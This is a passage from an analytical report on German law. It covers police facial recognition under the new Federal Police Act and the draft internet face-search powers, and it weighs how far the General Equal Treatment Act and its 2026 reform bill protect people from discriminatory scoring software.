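That older law may not authorize even routine searches. German police have used facial recognition to identify unknown suspects for about two decades, and in *Automatisierte Gesichtserkennung in der Strafverfolgung* the legal scholar Johanna Hahn argues that they have no legal basis for it. According to a review by Schiemann (2026), she proposes a law that would precisely define the occasion, purpose and limits of a search, require the police to notify people and allow effective oversight. She sees the AI Act as an outer framework within which Germany should now make its own rules.

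### Live recognition becomes law

Germany has begun to do so, starting with live searches. In July 2026 the governing parties, CDU/CSU and SPD, proposed an amendment to the Federal Police bill that would allow the force to match live camera images, according to *Bundespolizei soll biometrische Gesichtserkennung erhalten* (2026). The Bundestag voted for the bill that month, but fell short of the required majority of all its members. On 25 September it repeated the final vote, without debate, on the version the interior committee had amended (Hausding, *Schlussabstimmung über die Modernisierung des Bundespolizeigesetzes*, 2026). This time the bill won the required majority, and the Bundesrat also approved it, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *Neue Befugnisse für Bundespolizei* (2026).

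Supporters want the reform to help the force combat extremism and people smuggling, and stop people who must leave the country from going into hiding, according to n-tv's *Bundespolizei bekommt neue Befugnisse* (2026). From the institute's point of view, the worrying part is the combination of powers. taz's *Bundestag beschließt Live-Gesichtserkennung* (2026) lists checks without suspicion, live matching and the use of AI. The institute criticised the force's stops in 2023, and the force is now gaining a tool that can direct officers to more people.

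Hesse already has a law on live recognition, which the Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte (GFF) is challenging in court. In its *Klagebegründung an das Verwaltungsgericht Frankfurt am Main* (2026), the GFF mainly objects that the law is too vague, because it does not define clearly enough when the police may use the technology and contains no binding rules for setting the minimum similarity threshold. The GFF also argues that the law permits use without a sufficiently concrete danger to especially important interests, and that its rules for urgent cases do not meet the requirements of the AI Act.

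The point about the threshold is a good one. In the station example, changing the threshold cut false alarms from 100 to 10, so a law that lets the police alone choose it also lets them decide how many innocent people they will stop. Lawmakers could cap the false alarm rate, overall and for each group, and require independent tests. A fixed threshold in the law would be a poor remedy because similarity scores from different products are not comparable.

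### Searching the internet for faces

The other project is more contentious. Section 98d of the draft Code of Criminal Procedure would let investigators match a face against publicly accessible images online, and the accompanying police bills would give similar powers to the Federal Criminal Police Office (BKA) and the Federal Police. An earlier attempt failed in the Bundesrat in 2024. The interior ministry produced new drafts in June 2025 and revised them in March 2026, when the justice ministry published its own. The government presented the package in late April. The interior committee heard eight experts on 21 September, before the Bundestag had voted on the package and four days before the separate vote on the Federal Police Act.

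At the hearing described in Köver's *Sachverständige halten Gesetzentwürfe für verfassungswidrig* (2026), Martina Link, the BKA's vice-president, called the powers up to date and praised the drafts for not tying the police to a particular technology. Alexander Poitz of the police union GdP said that the drafts clearly separate public data from protected private communication, and that the police could retrieve sensitive data only for a specific reason and under set conditions. Almost everyone except the police representatives wanted changes, and some wanted the bills dropped. The Bundestag's *Geteiltes Echo zur Stärkung digitaler Ermittlungsbefugnisse* (2026) also records views ranging from approval to complete rejection.

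The main legal dispute is about the database behind such a search. The AI Act bans AI systems that create or expand facial recognition databases through untargeted scraping of images from the internet or surveillance cameras, with no exception for the police. The question is therefore whether the police could search the internet without such a database. According to Köver, *Braucht die Polizei eine Datenbank zum biometrischen Abgleich?* (Lewandowski, 2025), written for AlgorithmWatch, and the Bundestag's research service both concluded that a photo search is impossible without a database.

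To find one suspect among billions of pictures, a search engine needs templates of those pictures in advance, since it cannot download and convert the whole internet for every query. The database therefore has to include everyone else before the police start looking for one person. This also weakens Poitz's point about specific reasons, because they limit the searches but not the collection of pictures.

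Link answers that the police could use an outside provider, such as the face search engine PimEyes, instead of collecting the images themselves. Köver objects that such providers break the AI Act too. The Act's wording partly supports Link, because the ban covers systems that build or expand a database and does not expressly mention a customer who searches it. But it would be strange if the state could pay for searches of a database it may not build, and a court might well see this as circumvention. Separately, EU data protection law allows the police to process biometric data only where strictly necessary.

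Pia Sombetzki of AlgorithmWatch told the committee that people would have to assume their faces and voices were in the database, and that the bills' deletion duties would achieve nothing in practice. She expects some people to withdraw from public life. Digitale Gesellschaft (2025) and other groups had similarly predicted in an open letter that people might stop sharing photos or avoid activities where someone could take and post pictures. Both predictions are plausible, particularly for demonstrations, but neither is backed by a measurement of how many people would change their behaviour.

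The government relies on the Constitutional Court's case law on video surveillance and number plate scanning. Markus Löffelmann, a law professor at the federal university for public administration, thinks this case law does not transfer to internet face searches because the data they involve deserve more protection. He also found the conditions for a search and the procedural safeguards insufficient. His criticism is harder for the government to dismiss than a general rejection of surveillance because it concerns the quality of the statute.

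### The bills by the institute's standards

Öktem's six elements apply to the police as much as to a benefits office, and the plan to use commercial providers fits them badly. The state could become the customer of a company that ignores the standards the state is supposed to enforce. The police could also hardly check a private index of unknown origin for discrimination unless the provider gave them access to it.

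The open wording that Link welcomed makes impact assessment harder, because Parliament cannot know the error rates of a product that the police have not yet chosen. The assessment therefore has to come at procurement. EDPB (2023), guidelines from the EU's data protection board, includes a practical guide that covers a project from its start, through procurement, to the period after deployment. A clause that made the purchase conditional on such an assessment would keep the wording open and still meet Öktem's first demand.

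Transparency and access to justice are harder to provide. Notifying everyone the police identified would not help the strangers whom an officer looked at and rejected as matches, or the millions whose photographs made the search possible. AlgorithmWatch (2026) sees transparency, protection from discrimination and effective legal remedies at risk, and argues that the purposes named in the drafts do not justify these risks.

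The comparison is less one-sided on discrimination. An internet database would not consist mostly of asylum seekers, so false matches might fall more evenly than they do with INPOL. But error rates would still be unequal, and police would still choose whose picture to search for. Humanistische Union's *Lex Palantir gefährdet Grundrechte* quotes the lawyer Lukas Theune, who says that AI in public authorities particularly discriminates against people who are already marginalised. This is a general warning, but lawmakers would need measurements of face search systems.

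The package also singles out asylum seekers. It would let the Federal Office for Migration and Refugees identify them through internet face searches, even if they are not suspected of a crime. The Gesellschaft für Informatik (2025), the German computer scientists' association, had already opposed the June 2025 drafts, which included this extension of the Asylum Act. The state has an interest in knowing who is applying for protection, especially when they have no papers. But a false match with a stranger's profile could cast doubt on an applicant's account of their origins, and the applicant would need to see the match to contest it.

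A second part of the bills would let the police link and analyse large datasets automatically. Löffelmann called this probably the most powerful instrument lawmakers had been asked to decide on in 25 years. Rohrbach (2026), in *Wegducken vor den Fragen des digitalen Zeitalters*, criticises the drafts for leaving open how they would prevent discrimination, keep humans in control and give people effective legal protection. Those gaps also matter for face searches if the police feed an uncertain match into the analysis, because later users may see a name without the similarity score behind it.

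## The General Equal Treatment Act and its reform

The AGG mostly governs employers, landlords and other private parties, who may score people with the same kind of software that a benefits office uses. A government bill to amend the Act was still in a Bundestag committee in October 2026.

### How a claim works

A claimant has to link worse treatment, direct or indirect, to a characteristic listed in section 1 of the AGG: race or ethnic origin, sex, religion or belief, disability, age, or sexual identity. The list is closed, so nationality and social status are not covered in themselves.

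The Act gives broader protection in employment than in private contracts. In employment it covers all these characteristics, from the application onwards. In private contracts it bans discrimination because of race or ethnic origin in nearly every offer of goods, services or housing to the public. For most other characteristics, the ban covers only private insurance and mass transactions, which are contracts a business makes in large numbers on comparable terms, regardless of who the customer is. Lettings by a landlord with no more than 50 flats usually do not count as mass transactions.

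Section 22 eases the burden of proof in two steps. The claimant must first prove facts that suggest discrimination because of a protected characteristic. The other side must then prove that it did not discriminate. If an employer advertises for someone "young" and rejects a 58-year-old, the advert will normally be enough to meet the first requirement.

Claimants have two months to assert a claim. A rejected applicant seeking compensation from the employer then has another three months to sue. Under the statute, the two months start with the rejection, but the EU Court of Justice held in *Bulicke* (2010) that they cannot start until the applicant knows of the alleged discrimination. Against landlords and other contract partners, a person can assert a claim late only if they missed the deadline through no fault of their own.

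In most cases only the person affected can sue. Works councils and trade unions can take an employer to court over gross breaches, but they cannot claim an individual's compensation. Anti-discrimination associations may assist a claimant at a hearing but may not sue in their own name.

### Where software gets in the way

Suppose an employer receives 200 applications, half of them from women. Its scoring software deducts points for any gap of more than a year in a CV. Women are more likely to have such gaps because they more often stop work to look after children. The software therefore rejects 40 women and 10 men, who all receive the same rejection email.

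A woman among the 40 has no reason to suspect that her sex, or even software, played a part. Under *Bulicke*, her deadline may not start until she learns of the discrimination, but that is little help if she never does.

If she does suspect discrimination, her evidence is the gap between 40% and 10%, which only the employer or its supplier can calculate. In *Meister* (2012), another German case, the EU Court of Justice held that a rejected applicant has no right to learn whether the employer hired someone else. A court may, however, treat a refusal to give any information as one sign of discrimination. Spiecker genannt Döhmann and Towfigh (2023), in *The General Equal Treatment Act and the protection against discrimination*, a summary of their legal opinion for the Federal Anti-Discrimination Agency, conclude that section 22 is barely useful against such systems, because claimants generally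 need to know how the system works. That overstates the technical knowledge required, since rejection rates by sex would be enough without seeing the code, but she can't get those rates either.

The employer blames the supplier, and the supplier replies that the employer set the cut-off score. This dispute matters less for the applicant's own claim, because the employer rejected her and German labour courts have held employers responsible even for discriminatory adverts that others placed for them. But the employer may be unable to explain the score, and the supplier, who could explain it, owes her nothing under the AGG.

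### One score, three rejections

The same hypothetical woman also applies for a flat from a landlord with 30 flats and for a discretionary payment from a benefits office. Both use the same software and reject her because of the gap in her CV.

| | Job | Flat | Benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main law | AGG | AGG, but for sex usually only above 50 flats | Section 33c SGB I, Article 3 of the Basic Law |
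| Burden of proof | Eased by section 22 | Eased where the AGG applies | Not eased, but the court investigates the facts itself |
| First deadline | Two months | Two months | Normally one month to object |
| Money for the discrimination itself | Damages and compensation | Damages and compensation, where the AGG applies | State liability, if an official was at fault |

The AGG helps her against the employer, provided she can get the figures. The employer would have to show that rejecting people with gaps is an appropriate and necessary way to reach a legitimate aim, which is difficult if the job does not depend on recent practice. She could then claim compensation, limited to three months' pay if she would not have got the job even without the discrimination, but she could not demand the job.

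She usually has no AGG claim against this landlord. If the software had instead used a proxy for ethnic origin, the size of the landlord's business would not matter. Data protection law offers her some help in either case. The EU Court of Justice decided in the *SCHUFA* case (2023) that producing a score counts as an automated decision if the recipient draws strongly on it, and people may ask for the logic behind such a decision. But the answer would cover only her own score, not how women fared as a group. The AI Act may not help much either, because its high-risk list does not mention tenant selection.

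The AGG refers claims for social benefits to section 33c of Book I of the Social Code (SGB I). That section bans discrimination only on grounds of race, ethnic origin or disability, so it does not cover her case, and it creates no entitlement of its own. (For careers advice and training, section 19a of Book IV covers all the AGG characteristics.) She has to rely on Article 3 of the Basic Law, the constitution, which binds every authority and expressly prohibits disadvantaging anyone because of sex. The Federal Constitutional Court has applied that ban to neutral rules that mainly disadvantage women.

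She is better off here than with the employer in that the social court must establish the facts on its own initiative and charges her no court fees. If the law entitled everyone who met fixed conditions to the payment, she could also win without mentioning discrimination, since a low score would not be one of those conditions. But she has no realistic route to compensation. The Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte's *Stellungnahme zum Entwurf eines Zweiten Gesetzes zur Änderung des Allgemeinen Gleichbehandlungsgesetzes* (2026) calls state liability claims useless for this purpose, because the claimant bears the full burden of proof and must show fault.

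### What the institute asked for

The German Institute for Human Rights devoted a chapter of its October 2023 parallel report to the General Equal Treatment Act (AGG). The UN anti-racism committee had already asked Germany in 2015 to look for gaps in the Act. An independent panel evaluated it for the Federal Anti-Discrimination Agency in 2016, but the government did not take up the demands that UN committees and civil society organisations had made. The coalition that took office in 2021 promised to close the gaps, but two years later the justice ministry had still not presented a reform.

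The institute itself argues that, after 17 years, Germany should revise the Act, follow the UN committees' advice and use what anti-discrimination bodies and advice centres know about the Act's practical problems. It also wants Germany to keep expanding the advice centres and to fund them permanently. The chapter does not mention algorithms.

The institute drafts no clauses but cites recommendations from others. The most useful one for software cases came from the UN committee on the rights of persons with disabilities, which had just proposed changing section 22 so that the eased burden of proof also covers whether a disadvantage exists. In the CV example, the disadvantage consists of the two rejection rates, so this change would help at the point where the applicant gets stuck. The committee also asked for explicit protection against discrimination on several grounds at once, and for a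 ban on discrimination that binds all private providers of goods and services to the public.

Advice centres also matter because an adviser who has seen twenty rejections from the same landlord may notice a pattern that a tenant with one rejection would miss. The agency selected 35 advice projects for funding in 2023, from 103 applications. In a statement three years later, the Bundesrat reported that some Länder had completely dismantled their centres when the money ran out, and it asked whether the AGG could guarantee federal funding. The federal government, which forwarded the statement with its reply, saw no need to change its bill (Bundesregierung, 2026).

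### The 2023 legal opinion

The detailed discussion of the AGG and algorithms comes from the agency's legal opinion, not the institute. Spiecker genannt Döhmann and Towfigh argue that the Act does not fit systems that sort people into groups by correlation. They find that it is often impossible to say whether such a system discriminates directly or indirectly. They also consider discrimination based on correlations not to be covered by the Act, because its protection refers to individual characteristics.

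The last point goes too far. A deduction for CV gaps works entirely by correlation, and the existing ban on indirect discrimination can cover it. The law does have a gap where a system disadvantages people through a combination of data that matches no protected characteristic, or none that anyone can identify. It is debatable whether anti-discrimination law should cover cases where the data matches no protected characteristic.

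Their proposals fall into two groups. Those on liability would:

- add a characteristic to section 1 that covers discrimination based on correlations;
- extend the Act to developers and service providers;
- let a user of a system justify indirect discrimination only if the system is shown to be discrimination-proof;
- interpret the eased burden of proof so that it also works for algorithms.

The other proposals concern enforcement. The agency would get comprehensive rights to information from the systems' users, the investigation rights under the AI Act and the right to bring collective actions. Anti-discrimination organisations could bring representative actions. An independent arbitration service at the agency would handle disputes, and a system's users would have to take part if the person affected asked them to.

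The enforcement proposals look stronger to me on the CV example than a new characteristic would.

 Sex is already on the list, and what the applicant lacks is the figures.

### The 2026 bill

The family and justice ministries circulated a draft on 13 April 2026, and the cabinet adopted a bill on 6 May. The main changes in the Bundesregierung's *Entwurf eines Zweiten Gesetzes zur Änderung des Allgemeinen Gleichbehandlungsgesetzes* (2026) are these:

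- Claimants get four months to assert a claim instead of two.
- The ban on sex discrimination extends beyond mass transactions to other goods and services that providers offer without regard to the person. The European Commission had objected to the old limit in 2015.
- Protection against sexual harassment, and against discrimination because of pregnancy or motherhood, applies in every area the Act covers.
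- A free conciliation service opens at the Federal Anti-Discrimination Agency.
- The agency may assist claimants in court or, if a court asks, give an opinion on important legal questions. It may not do both in the same case.

The second change could help the prospective tenant, because the government intends it to make the 50-flat threshold irrelevant to sex discrimination. A court might still have to decide whether a landlord who scores every applicant is letting flats "without regard to the person".

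The conciliation service is a weaker form of one idea in the legal opinion. A conciliator qualified to be a judge tries to settle the dispute and, if that fails, issues a non-binding assessment of the facts and the law. Section 22 applies, and a claimant can meet the deadline by applying for conciliation in time. The conciliator may ask the other side for documents, which could include the rejection rates. But the Bundesrat pointed out that the bill provides no way to enforce such a request, and that conciliation would probably fail if the other side did not cooperate. The government expects about 480 applications a year.

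The bill contains no provision on automated decisions and does not extend the Act to public authorities. On 12 June the Bundesrat asked the government to examine how the law could protect people effectively from algorithmic discrimination. It noted that the Act does not define algorithmic discrimination and suggested looking at the burden of proof as well.

The German government replied that the AGG is technology-neutral, so unjustified discrimination is unlawful whether a human or an AI system carries it out. It admitted that people usually don't know how a system works and so cannot fully prove their case. It relies on the courts to address this, because in comparable situations they require the better-informed side to explain what happened. It wants to wait for similar case law on algorithms, and points out that data protection law also limits fully automated decisions. It is still examining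 whether further legislation is needed.

The first half of this reply is right, and it answers the claim that the AGG offers nothing against algorithms. The second half is weak because courts can develop case law only if people sue, and most of the people concerned do not know they have a reason to.

The Bundestag debate that Hausding (2026) announced for 11 June in *Erste Lesung zur Novelle des Allgemeinen Gleichbehandlungsgesetzes* was only the bill's first reading. The government had wanted the law to take effect on 19 June, the EU deadline for the rules on equality bodies, but the Bundestag did not pass the bill that month. Experts disagreed about it at a hearing of the legal affairs committee on 5 October, according to the Bundestag's *Expertenstreit um die Novelle zum Antidiskriminierungsgesetz* (2026). At the end of October it was still a bill, and the old Act, with its two-month deadline,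 remained in force.

### Too little reform or too much liability

The ministries gave associations four days to comment on the draft, which the GFF said made proper participation enormously difficult. The *Stellungnahme* (2026) by the Deutscher Juristinnenbund, the association of women lawyers, also remarks on the very short time, but welcomes the aim of making protection more effective.

The Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte sees little more in the bill's substance than the minimum that EU law requires. The family ministry largely concedes this. In its answers on the bill, the ministry (BMBFSFJ 2026) explains that the longer deadline goes beyond EU requirements, and that the ministries could not agree on wider changes. The SPD-Fraktion, the parliamentary group of one of the governing parties, welcomes the bill in *Wir stärken den Diskriminierungsschutz* (2026) but calls for a substantial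 reform to follow.

The GFF considers four months far too short, because people need time to recognise discrimination, get advice and decide whether to sue. It wants the ordinary three-year limitation period, or at least twelve months. The trade union federation DGB also considers four months too short in its *Stellungnahme zum Referentenentwurf des Bundesministeriums für Bildung, Familie, Senioren, Frauen und Jugend*. Stein (2026), in *Diskriminierungsschutz im Arbeitsverhältnis ist eine Machtfrage*, doubts that deadlines are the main problem for employees, who have to enforce their rights against a more powerful employer.

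The GFF wants developers, suppliers and users of algorithms to disclose how their systems work, and says the Federal Anti-Discrimination Agency wants this too. The agency, headed by the federal commissioner Ferda Ataman, had already published its own list of proposed changes to the AGG in July 2023. The GFF also calls for associations to have a right to sue, since algorithmic discrimination often shows up only in statistics. This right is its best proposal for the CV example, where no single rejection looks suspicious. The GFF also wants the AGG, or a separate federal law, to cover public authorities. Berlin already has such a law for its own authorities, with a deadline of at least a year and a right for associations to sue. A Bundestag motion from June 2026 also criticises the AGG's failure to cover state action, and calls for the agency to have a role under Article 77 of the AI Act.

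Employers have reasons to resist wider liability. A law firm's note for employers, Loschelder (2026), describes the bill's changes as modest and the longer deadline as the most relevant in practice. To be able to defend itself, an employer has to keep rejected applicants' files until they can no longer sue. With four months to assert a claim and three more to go to court, employers would have to keep the files for at least seven months instead of five. A three-year period would require them to store a great deal of personal data about people they never hired. The government expects the bill's cost to businesses to be negligible.

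Making developers liable could hold a supplier responsible for decisions it did not make, since it may not know which jobs a customer fills with its software or where the customer sets the cut-off. That is a reason to limit the supplier's liability to what it controls, such as the training data and documentation, rather than exempt it. Disclosure can also expose trade secrets, although rejection rates by group would reveal little about the code.

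The business objection is strongest against the demand that a system be discrimination-proof. If two groups differ in how often their members later miss a payment, an imperfect score generally cannot be equally reliable for both and also produce equal rates of false alarms. Meeting one standard could therefore cause a firm to fail the other. Lawmakers would have to specify which measure applies and how large a difference they will accept, but neither the legal opinion's summary nor the bill does so.
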